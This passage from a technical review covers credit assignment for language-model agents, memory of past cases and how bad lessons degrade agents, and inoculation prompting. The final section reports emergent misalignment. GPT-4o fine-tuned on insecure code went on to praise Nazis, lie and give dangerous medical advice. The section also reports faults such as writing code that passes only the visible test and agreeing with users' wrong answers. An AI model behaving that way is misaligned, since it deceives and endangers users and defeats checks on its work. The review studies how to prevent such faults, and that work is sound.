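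He and colleagues describe the pooled advantages as severely biased. They use "bias" to mean the average error in the advantage itself. The table for the basket page contains such errors, but they don't necessarily mean that training pushes the agent in the wrong direction.

Suppose the agent's prompt includes its history h, and let b(h) be the average that its returns are compared with. As long as b(h) doesn't depend on the action, its contribution to the expected update is

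Σₐ π(a|h) ∇log π(a|h) b(h) = b(h) ∇ Σₐ π(a|h) = b(h) ∇1 = 0

where π(a|h) is the probability of action a, and ∇log π(a|h) is the change in the model's parameters that makes a more likely. The probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every advantage can't make all of them more likely. On average, the extra pushes cancel.

In the example, suppose the agent has the right item and is equally likely to check out or search. A single parameter controls its preference for checking out. Each step adds half its advantage to that parameter if the agent checks out, and subtracts half its advantage if the agent searches. With the pooled average, checking out changes the parameter by +0.2 and searching changes it by −0.1, for a mean of +0.05. With the average for the agent's own history, both actions change it by +0.05. The expected update is the same, so the agent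 learns to check out either way.

Merging states A and B caused lasting harm because the learner bootstrapped from their shared value. GiGPO uses the full return that followed each step and only compares it with the pooled value. But the pooled value's effect cancels out only on average and under certain conditions, so it can still do harm in several ways.

The pooled average makes updates noisy because every search with the right item pushes the agent the wrong way, and only the larger pushes from checking out correct this. When eight runs reach the page with the right item, two or fewer check out about one time in seven, and the combined update from all eight then favours searching. Comparing runs with the same history removes this source of noise, but an average over two or three steps is also noisy. *AdaStep* (2026) varies the weight of the step comparison from state to state to deal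 with noisy returns.

Small groups also weaken the update. Feng and colleagues show that, with F = 1, including a run's own return in the average for a group of N only multiplies its advantage by (N − 1)/N, compared with averaging over the other runs. This is harmless when every group has eight members, but step groups vary in size. By the same arithmetic, the factor is 7/8 for a group of eight but only 1/2 for a pair.

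Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each situation counts. The returns from checking out and searching differ by 0.2 among runs with the right item and by 0.6 among runs with the wrong one. After scaling within each history, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, so a minor delay counts as much as a failed purchase. The standard deviation also depends on which actions the agent happened to take, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

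*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect for whole runs. If 75% of runs succeed, each failure gets an advantage of −1.73 and each success gets 0.58, even if the failures were bad luck. Feng and colleagues found that leaving out the scaling helped on WebShop and some of the harder ALFWorld chores, but made little difference on ALFWorld overall.

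The average for a step can include later steps of the same run. In the search example, the run that clicked the wrong item came back to the results page, so its later click is part of the average for its earlier one. The later click happened only because of the earlier one, so the average depends on the action. The proof therefore no longer applies, and GiGPO's step comparison is not guaranteed to leave the expected update unchanged, even without scaling. The effect may sometimes be useful, since in a successful run a detour always has a lower discounted return than the step that finally worked.

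If the agent's prompt doesn't show which item is in the basket, the agent has to behave the same way whether the item is right or wrong. Checking out then returns 0.5 on average and searching returns 0.7, so the agent learns to keep searching even when it has the right item. This problem is called aliasing. Comparing runs that share the same history doesn't fix it, because the advantages still average −0.1 for checking out and +0.1 for searching. The agent needs more information in its prompt.

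GiGPO's own prompts can cause this problem. In one of them, the agent has to choose a shirt's fit, colour and size, but the prompt shows only the last two steps, so after three choices the first is no longer visible. This may partly explain why four steps of history worked better than two. Where HGPO improves on GiGPO, the gain seems more likely to come from less noise than from a corrected direction of learning.

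### Steps that match nothing

Strict matching leads to the opposite problem, a splitting error. If a step is alone in its group, its return equals the group average, so its step advantage is zero no matter how good or bad the step was.

Estimates of how often a step matches no other step vary widely. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *BiPACE*, found that 34.2% of GiGPO's groups on ALFWorld had a single member early in training, falling to 20.7% later. *GAGPO* (2026) counts steps instead of groups and reports 7.0% and 4.7% at two points in training. These figures are compatible because larger groups contain more of the steps. If 21 steps form one group of twenty and one group of one, half of the groups have a single member, but only about 5% of the steps are unmatched. Fang and colleagues report 30–36% as a share of steps, which is hard to reconcile with *GAGPO*'s figures unless it is actually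 a share of groups.

Requiring a shared history makes matches much rarer. In He and colleagues' experiments with the smaller model, only 19% of steps on ALFWorld and 9% on WebShop had a match that shared four earlier pages. Fan and Liu found that 44.5% of steps on ALFWorld and 33.7% on WebShop got no signal from comparisons with matching histories, either because nothing matched or because all the matches had the same return.

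GiGPO still gives an unmatched step the advantage of its whole run. This can be misleading, because a good step in a failed run then counts as bad. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) tries to correct this. HGPO normally leaves out the whole-run comparison, so the agent learns nothing from a step that doesn't match any other even on its current page.

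### Matching by similarity

Feng and colleagues suggested that later methods could match steps by similarity instead of identity, and several groups tried this in 2026. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) matches structured observations exactly and uses similarity only for free text.

Fang and colleagues' method, ProxMO, compares each step with a weighted average over all steps in runs of the same task, instead of sorting steps into groups. The weights depend on how many words two observations share, with rare words counting for more. This weighting resembles the kernels used for the delivery robot's memories, with a temperature setting in place of the kernel's width. At the temperature they used, 0.1, an observation with a similarity of 0.8 gets 14% of the weight of an identical one.

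In the formula, each step is its own closest match. If a step has only one neighbour, with a similarity of 0.8, its own return gets 88% of the weight in the average, so its advantage is only 12% of the difference between the two returns. The method therefore reduces the problem of unmatched steps without removing it. Shared words can also mislead, since two product pages may differ only in the one word that matters.

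Wang and colleagues instead group steps by the language model's internal activity as it finishes reading the prompt. They treat this as a stand-in for bisimulation, reasoning that the model processes equivalent situations similarly. Early in training, the share of single-member groups fell from 34.2% to 17.3%. They prove a limit on the error in the comparison average, but the proof assumes that nearby steps are close in a bisimulation-like distance, which similar internal activity doesn't guarantee.

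Their method, BiPACE, also replaces a single step's return with the average return of all steps in the group that took the same action. In the basket example, this would average the returns of several checkouts before comparing checking out with searching. With the 7B model on ALFWorld, the new groups alone added 2.2 percentage points to GiGPO's success rate, while the groups and action averages together added 6.3. With action averages still in use, the success rate was 95.4% when steps were grouped by overlapping strings of characters and 97.1% when they were grouped by the model's internal activity. Using internal activity therefore helped somewhat, but most of the gain did not depend on it.

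Fan and Liu warn that steps can look alike and still call for different behaviour. Their method, ProGPO, compares actions only between steps that match exactly, and uses similar steps only to help estimate the value of a state. A step then gets extra credit if it leads to a state with a higher value:

A_transition = V(next state) − V(current state)

The table compares the three methods with the GiGPO results in each study, using the 1.5B model. BiPACE trained for longer than GiGPO on ALFWorld, so its advantage there is partly due to the extra training.

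| Method | What counts as similar | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxMO | Shared words | 85.2% | 90.6% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| BiPACE | The model's internal activity | 86.7% | 93.5% | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| ProGPO | Exact match for actions, internal activity for values | 85.5% | 90.1% | 67.6% | 71.5% |

Transition credit brings back the danger of merging states with different values. Adding the right item to the basket leads to the same page as adding the wrong one. If that page has a value of 0.6, both additions get the same credit, just as the shared row M made A and B look equally good.

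Fan and Liu reduce this risk by combining value estimates for different lengths of history, giving more weight to large groups with consistent returns. In the basket example, combining the estimate for the page alone with the one that includes the previous page gives a value of about 0.86 with the right item and 0.47 with the wrong one. The true values are 0.9 and 0.3, so the estimates are still too close together, but adding the right item now gets more credit. With transition credit, 33.1% of steps on ALFWorld and 22.3% on WebShop still had an advantage of zero.

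## Language-model agents that look up past cases

GiGPO and the methods that followed it update the language model's parameters by comparing matching steps. An agent can also learn from experience without changing these parameters. It keeps records of earlier tasks, searches them for tasks that resemble the new one, and adds what it finds to its prompt. The search therefore determines which past experience the agent uses.

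Looking up past cases is a form of *case-based reasoning*, which solves new problems by adapting the solutions to old ones. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose an agent answers doctors' questions about a hospital database by writing short programs, and a doctor asks how many patients had a blood test in May. The agent retrieves a similar question and the program that answered it. It reuses the program, changing names and dates to fit. It then checks the result by running the program or asking an expert, and revises whatever is wrong. Finally, it retains the new question and the corrected program as a case for later use.

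*Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* describes a version of the case-based reasoning cycle in which reusing a past case produces only a suggested solution. The revision step confirms it through a real-world test or a teacher's evaluation. An agent that skips this step stores suggestions as if they were confirmed.

### The nearest case and the easiest to adapt

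Standard systems retrieve the case closest in meaning to the new problem. Smyth and Keane, in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, argue that the best case to retrieve is generally the easiest to adapt, because adaptation often takes a lot of work.

In the hospital example, the past question "How many patients had a blood transfusion in May?" differs from the new question by only one word. But if the database keeps transfusions in a separate table, most of the old program is useless. "Which urine tests did patient 12 have in June?" is worded less similarly, but its program already opens the table the agent needs, the one for laboratory tests. Retrieval by wording would then pick the wrong case, because it relies on similarly worded questions having similar solutions.

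### Remembering the best result

Reinforcement learning has a similar method, *episodic control*, which repeats actions that worked well before. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, store the highest return the agent has ever received for each action in each state:

Q(s, a) ← max(Q(s, a), G)

Here G is the return the agent has just received. In a state it has never visited, the agent estimates each action's value by averaging the stored values from the k nearest states where it took that action. This is the delivery robot's weighted average, with equal weights for the k nearest states and zero for all other states.

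In five Atari games, the method initially learned faster than three standard neural-network methods, though some of these later overtook it in two games. The Atari agents returned to exactly the same state in 10–60% of cases. In a three-dimensional maze world, fewer than 0.1% of states matched exactly, so the agent almost always had to rely on similar past states. It still learned quickly to collect apples, but a neural network eventually found a more efficient way to do it.

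Neither the Atari games nor the mazes involved chance once an episode had started. Blundell and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where outcomes depend on luck, because a stored value can never fall. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages only 1. If the agent has tried the gamble once in each of 11 neighbouring states, the average stored value will be around 1, and the agent will normally play safe. After 20 tries in each state, almost nine in ten of the neighbours will have a stored value of 10, for an average of about 8.8, and the agent will gamble every time. More experience has made the estimate worse, and averaging over neighbours doesn't help because each stored value is the best result from that state.

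Storing every experience also takes a lot of memory. *Model-Free Episodic Control with Online State Aggregation* (Pinto, 2020) merges two records only if both their states and their returns are close. The second condition resembles McCallum's rule that merged states should share their value, and is meant to separate states that look alike but require different actions. With a cautious threshold, merging caused no significant loss in average score across six Atari games. But in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, any amount of merging lowered the agent's highest scores. Pinto suggests that fine details matter in these games, such as the small projectiles in Space Invaders, which barely change the distance between two pictures.

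### Learning which case to retrieve

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines case-based reasoning with reinforcement learning in an agent that researches questions on the web. One language model writes a plan, and another carries it out with search engines and other tools. The agent stores both successes and failures as cases, each consisting of the task, the final plan, and whether it succeeded.

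Its policy is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over all cases c in the memory M. μ(c | s, M) is the probability of retrieving case c in situation s, and p(a | s, c) is the probability that the language model chooses action a after reading that case. The language model doesn't change, so the agent can improve only by adding cases or by choosing better ones.

In the simpler version of Memento, the agent retrieves the cases whose task descriptions are most similar to the new one. In the other version, a small network learns to predict Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed if it sees case c. The training loss is

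−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the network predicts 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the agent succeeds and 1.61 when it fails. The agent then retrieves the cases with the highest predictions. Similarity here depends on how useful a case has been in comparable situations, which is close to what Smyth and Keane recommended.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two versions on open-ended questions over five rounds. The table gives their accuracy in three of the rounds.

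| How the agent chooses cases | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 78.7% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Most similar task | 79.8% | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| Highest predicted success | 80.5% | 84.1% | 85.4% |

Learned retrieval did best in every round, but its lead over plain similarity was never much more than one percentage point. The agent without cases improved by 5.8 points over the five rounds, more than either agent with cases, so the rise from round to round is not evidence that the growing memory helped.

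A separate test shows a larger benefit from having cases at all. The agent's score for matching the correct answer in meaning was 72.2 without cases, 77.9 with one, 78.5 with four and 78.1 with 32. Most of the benefit came from the first case, and increasing the number from four to 32 added nothing. On three sets of questions unlike those in memory, cases improved results by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

The network's training data record whether the agent succeeded with a case in its prompt, but not whether the case helped. If the model would have solved the task anyway, any case in its prompt will look useful. Finding out what a case contributed requires running the same task without it.

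### How closely agents copy

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what happens when agents retrieve their own earlier work. They used three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the language model:

| Agent's task | Test tasks | Cases at the start | Cases retrieved per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to answer questions about medical records | 2,392 | 100 | 4 |
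| Predicting a safe path for a car | 2,000 | 180 | 1 |
| Identifying attacks in network traffic | 1,200 | 100 | 3 |

Xiong and colleagues found that the more similar a retrieved task was to the current one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output. They call this *experience-following* and also found it with the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. An experiment with the driving agent gives better evidence. The researchers kept the retrieved cases but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones, and its performance immediately improved. The stored outputs therefore affect what the agent does, even when the retrieved situations are the same.

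Copying is useful if the stored output is right, but if it is wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake, store the result, and retrieve it later. The researchers tested four rules for adding to memory. Under the strictest, the agent stored a run only if it matched the known correct answer, to simulate review by a person.

| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
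|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agree with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The medical-records agent did worse when it stored every case, finishing with 2,411, than when it kept only its original 100. With the strict rule, it had 1,012 cases and answered more than twice as many questions correctly as with the original set. The driving agent did worse when it added cases that a language model had approved than when it added none.

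In the driving experiment, the gap between the agent's own paths and the correct ones widened when the agent stored every run or relied on the language model's approval. With the strict rule, the gap gradually closed. After about 2,000 runs, the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the correct ones.

### Failures that appear only with memory

An agent's average score can rise even though its memory causes new failures. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) study *memory-induced degradation*, in which an agent with memory fails at a task it can solve without memory. They used eight test sets, covering household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, tasks in phone apps, and customer service. All the agents used the same language model and built their memories from the same training runs, which the model had done without memory.

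Most of the memories contained *lessons*, short pieces of advice that a language model writes after reading a run. The only feedback is whether the run succeeded, so the model has to guess which of the many actions caused the outcome. A lesson can therefore be wrong even if it came from a successful run.

Lee and colleagues define an agent's *regression* as the share of tasks it solved without memory but fails with memory. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least two of three runs without memory. Because some failures would occur by chance, they ran the agent three more times without memory, and it failed 9.7% of the solved tasks. Only regression above that rate could count as harm from memory. Existing memory methods had similar or higher rates.

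Three successes in a row don't guarantee that an agent will solve the task again. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving a task three times in a row, and still has a 10% chance of failing the next attempt.

The researchers then examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three original runs. A language model compared each failed run with a successful run without memory, found the point where they diverged, and looked for signs that the agent had followed something in its memory. It found no such signs in 171 cases. The other 184, or 52%, fall into three groups.

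In 70 cases, the agent followed a *bad precedent*, a lesson that was wrong. One household task requires the agent to look at an object under a lit lamp. According to one lesson in memory, the task was complete once the object was next to the lamp. But in one of the runs that produced this lesson, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked it up. An agent with a vase followed the lesson, left the vase on the desk, and stopped too early.

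In 86 cases, the agent *misapplied a good precedent*. In 41 of these, the lesson did not apply to the new task. For example, one agent had learned to answer by text when a contact asks for information. It later received a message asking for an online order and a payment request, and failed the task by sending an unnecessary confirmation. In the other 45 cases, the lesson applied but the agent misused it. One agent copied a procedure for testing an electrical circuit so closely that it left out a step the new task required.

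In the remaining 28 cases, the agent *missed a better precedent*. For example, in one science experiment it had to find out whether a substance's temperature passed a threshold. It followed a lesson about measuring melting points and waited for the temperature to level off, although its memory also held a lesson to stop as soon as the thermometer passed the threshold.

The mix of faults depends on the kind of memory. ExpeL keeps a list of rules drawn from successful runs, ReasoningBank retrieves strategies from similar tasks, and AWM turns successful runs into general procedures. Lee and colleagues' method, WikiTrace, gives the agent lessons with links to the runs they came from. "Lessons alone" is the same set without the links.

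| Memory | Wrong lesson | Outside its scope | Misused | Better lesson missed | No link to memory | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 31 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 52 | 101 |
| ReasoningBank | 15 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 41 | 78 |
| AWM | 2 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 36 | 68 |
| Lessons alone | 15 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 62 |
| WikiTrace | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 46 |
| Total | 70 | 41 | 45 | 28 | 171 | 355 |

ExpeL raised the average score from 79.5 to 80.3, even though the agent failed 101 times on tasks it had solved every time without memory. ExpeL's main problem was wrong rules. AWM had hardly any of those, but its agents often used sound procedures in the wrong place or the wrong way.

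A better measure of similarity could not prevent all of these failures. Using a lesson outside its scope is a merging error, and missing a better lesson also involves misjudging which past experience fits. These two errors account for 69 of the 184 failures linked to memory. But the vase task was the kind of task the lamp lesson described, so a perfect search would always have found that lesson. An agent can also misuse a lesson that comes from the right past situation.

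These counts are approximate. The classification relies mainly on the agent's written reasoning and visible actions, so it could miss a lesson that influenced the agent but showed up in neither. An agent that cited a bad lesson might have failed even without it.

### Errors that return through new runs

Lee and colleagues kept the memory fixed during testing. Many agents instead keep adding lessons as they work, so a faulty lesson can influence the runs from which they draw later lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this cycle *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

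Suppose a household agent has a rule to search every cupboard before it heats food, even when the microwave is in plain view. Some of its runs will succeed anyway. When a language model reads these successful runs, it may conclude that searching the cupboards is part of the solution and write the rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't stop this, because the recorded runs still include the searches.

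Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this cycle by tracing which stored rules were in the agent's prompt during the runs that led to each new rule. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if at least one of the earlier rules in the prompt was also flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

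This fits error reproduction but doesn't establish it. A rule about hard tasks will tend to appear in failed runs even if the rule is correct, and later rules about the same tasks will look bad for the same reason. The researchers also had no record of how many rules were in each group. To show that errors reproduce, researchers would need to plant a known false rule, delete it after some runs, and check whether the agent writes it again.

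### Filtering what the agent stores

The simplest remedy is to keep bad cases out of memory. Xiong and colleagues' strict rule for doing this helped a lot, but it requires knowing the correct answer, which an agent at work usually doesn't. Asking a language model instead gave much weaker results.

A filter can also use evidence gathered after a case is stored. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a case if the agent has retrieved it several times with poor average results. This can remove a case that was correct in its original setting but misleading for tasks that look similar. With reliable evaluation, the rule raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% for medical records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. With a language model as the evaluator, it lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the evaluator's mistakes also caused the agent to delete good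 cases.

Deleting rarely used cases mainly saves space. When the medical-records agent also deleted them, it needed 248 cases instead of 1,012 and answered 42.9% of questions correctly.

An agent can reach a correct final answer despite some unsound steps. A filter based on success would keep the record of the agent that searches the cupboards, including its detour. Filtering also can't stop an agent from misapplying a good case, unless the case is deleted after later failures.

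### Linking lessons to their source runs

WikiTrace keeps all its lessons, including doubtful ones, and lets the agent check them. For each training run, a language model writes up to three lessons and a short explanation of why the run succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to this explanation and to the complete record of the run. For a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and the names of the three most similar runs. The agent is prompted to open the source when a lesson is too vague, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails.

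In one Minecraft task, an agent had two conflicting lessons about whether a certain way of crafting an item would work. The lesson against the method came from a failed run. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the method had worked, and used it. An agent with the same lessons but no links to the records of past runs followed the wrong lesson and failed.

Across the eight test sets, WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for lessons alone and 79.5 without memory. Its regression rate was 4.5%, compared with 6.5% for lessons alone and 9.7% for rerunning the agent, so both kinds of memory prevented more chance failures than the number of new failures they caused. The links cost about 17% more per task. With a second language model, tested on three of the sets, WikiTrace's advantage over lessons alone was smaller, at 1.8 points.

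The links halved failures caused by wrong or out-of-scope lessons, from 26 to 13. With the links, the agent missed a better lesson 9 times instead of 10 and misused a lesson 6 times instead of 2. These last two changes are too small to mean much, but checking a lesson's source would probably not help the agent find a better one elsewhere.

WikiTrace's success may not come only from reading the source runs. In the three simulated text worlds, the agent did 0.6 to 12.4 points better than with lessons alone even in runs where it never opened a source. It also reported using 19–28% fewer lessons in these runs. The instruction to check lessons may have made it more selective. The advantage over lessons alone was still larger when the agent did open a source, especially after something had gone wrong. It was 10.4 points in those cases and 3.7 when the agent looked without a problem. But the agent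 chose when to look, so these runs may have differed in other ways too.

WikiTrace puts every lesson in the prompt, so it doesn't risk retrieving the wrong ones. Once there are too many lessons to fit, the agent will have to search them, and the search may miss the best one.

### Writing lessons afresh for each task

Wang and colleagues' method, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five similar runs. It can read them directly, or ask a language model to extract useful actions or build a plan from the successes, or to write warnings from the failures. It discards this guidance after the task.

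The agent chooses among these four options by looking up how well each one worked on similar tasks. It averages each option's past rewards, giving more weight to similar and recent tasks, then subtracts a small penalty for writing guidance and adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

For example, suppose an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. Warnings have earned an average reward of 0.85 on similar tasks. Subtracting a penalty of 0.20 and adding a bonus of 0.54 gives them a score of 1.19, compared with 0.84 for a plan. The agent therefore chooses warnings and looks at three past failures to write them. It had tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and wasted time searching for the microwave. The resulting warnings apply directly to the egg task, so they are less likely to be out of scope than a rule written for an earlier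 task.

The main experiment compared four kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of simulated science experiments, using three language models. The agents updated their memories over ten rounds of 50 training tasks and were then tested on other tasks. The table shows the average success rate over the three benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All |
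|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Past runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Past runs and stored lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Anti-Persistence | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest average with every model, but with Gemma it only narrowly beat keeping both runs and lessons, which did better on the science tasks (56.3% compared with 54.1%). On ALFWorld with Gemma, Reflexion, an older method that stores the agent's written reflections, scored 98.0% and Anti-Persistence 97.3%. Gemma also scored highest of the three models when none had memory, so a stronger model may be better at ignoring bad lessons, though three models are too few to tell.

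Writing new guidance did not increase the number of calls to the language model. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for an agent that reads past runs, partly because Anti-Persistence often read the runs directly and sometimes finished sooner.

Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use the runs, so it differs from the other memories in more than one way. A closer comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks, and discarding it worked better in all four settings. With Llama on ALFWorld, success was 54.7% without stored guidance and 26.7% with it, while for Qwen the difference was only 3.3 points. Stored guidance may have lowered success because it was wrong or because it took up prompt space that better examples could have used.

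An agent that discards guidance can still repeat errors, because bad advice can shape a run and the agent may later draw the same advice from that run. Discarding guidance also loses useful lessons. In a small test on 30 phone-app tasks, Wang and colleagues gave an agent rules they had prepared in advance. The agent solved 23% of the tasks without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. That is about five more tasks with correct rules and about one fewer with incorrect rules.

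Combining the remedies can lower success. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before an agent stored it, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that looks sound on its own can apparently still interfere with guidance written for the task at hand.

Lee and colleagues found more benefit from stored lessons, which raised their agent's average score by 7.5 points even without links. One likely reason is that their lessons all came from runs without memory, so earlier lessons could not have influenced later ones. Wang and colleagues' agents went through ten rounds in which each new lesson could depend on old ones. The two studies also used different models and mostly different tasks, so this feedback cycle is only one possible explanation.

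## Training prompts that tell a language model which situation it is in

A stored lesson changes what a language model reads before it acts but does not change its parameters. Prompts can also be used during training, when the parameters do change. Putting the same instruction before every training example can affect how broadly the model applies what it learns from those examples. Since 2025, researchers have used such instructions to keep a fault in the training data from affecting the model's behavior in other situations.

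### From insecure code to unrelated conversations

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code that the user didn't want and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

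This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called *emergent misalignment*. The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another language model judges the answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The fault spread more strongly to situations closer to the training data, but it also reached far more situations than a trainer would expect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

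Betley and colleagues ran two controls, and neither produced broadly misaligned models. In one, models were trained to give secure code in reply to the same requests. In the other, they were trained to give the same insecure code to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Since the second control changed only the requests, the insecure code alone can't explain the misconduct. They suggest that slipping insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies malice in a way that giving it to a teacher does not. As with the proxy goals in games, the training data fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one.

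### Asking for the fault in training

Two papers from October 2025 turned this observation into a method, *inoculation prompting*. The trainer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without it, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals.

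Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example of insecure code during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment. The same method worked for two other datasets. One of these contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it without the prompt had also made models misaligned.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings where a model can learn both a useful skill and a fault from the same data.

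| Task | Fault in the training data | Request added in training | Result once the request was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | The code works only for the test in the prompt | Write code that passes only that test | More correct solutions and less cheating than with ordinary training |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambience always score high | Give such reviews higher scores | The best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
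| Checking users' arithmetic | The user is always right | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually at a small cost in accuracy |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Persuasive replies are also toxic | Write a mean reply | Four of five requests reduced harassment more than a safety instruction added only at test time |

Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the request much less effective in the arithmetic task. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the request that most strongly produces the fault in the model before training. In four of five cases, the correlation between this strength and the later protection was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no request produced the fault before training, so the rule could not be used to choose among them.

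*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated three of these tasks on larger models. It used a variant from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) that adds clean examples without the request.

| Fault | Model | Ordinary training | Inoculation with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that works only for the visible test | Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% |
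| | Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| | OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | Qwen | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| | OLMo | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Harassment score (0 to 100) | Qwen | 24.7 | 18.2 |
| | Gemma | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| | OLMo | 8.8 | 20.3 |

The method nearly eliminated the coding fault, but the other results were mixed, and OLMo's harassment score more than doubled. Some of the improvement may have come from the clean examples.

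### How a request can limit what a model learns

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the training examples less surprising, so the model has to change less to fit them. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the probability p of a fault depends on a general tendency g and an effect c that the prompt adds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = g + c

At first the model shows the fault 1% of the time, so g = −4.6. Training continues until the fault appears 99% of the time under the training prompt, which requires g + c = 4.6. Because every example includes the prompt, each update raises g and c by the same amount.

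| Training prompt | Fault under this prompt before training | Rise in g | Fault after training, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9.2 | 99% |
| Fixed but meaningless | 1% | 4.6 | 50% |
| Request for the fault | 90% | 1.2 | 3% |

The request helps in two ways. First, its meaning already accounts for most of the fault, which leaves less to learn. Second, because the request is always present, c absorbs half of the rest. A meaningless prompt helps only in the second way. The percentages are only illustrative, since real networks have billions of parameters.

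In this example, training also raises c by 1.2 when the request is present. If that increase is tied to the request's wording, a new prompt with similar wording but no relevant meaning would raise the fault rate from 3% to 10%. A model can therefore respond to both a prompt's meaning and its wording.

### Changing the meaning of the training prompt

Tan and colleagues used a placebo to test whether a training prompt's meaning matters. One prompt described a model that writes code for users and often makes subtle errors. The placebo was almost the same but did not mention errors. The first prompt protected against emergent misalignment, but the placebo and a meaningless string of characters did not. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the language C#, worked much worse than instructions that asked for the unwanted behavior.

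In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish and "You are Alice" with capital letters. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompts in this second stage worked about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish at keeping the model from learning to answer in Spanish by default. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, so a learned association doesn't always work as well as an explicit request.

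*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also compares requests for the fault with placebos, on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong request in the training prompt cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and requests protected better than placebos. Some protection remained when the request was still in the prompt during testing, which would not happen if the model had only tied the misconduct to the request.

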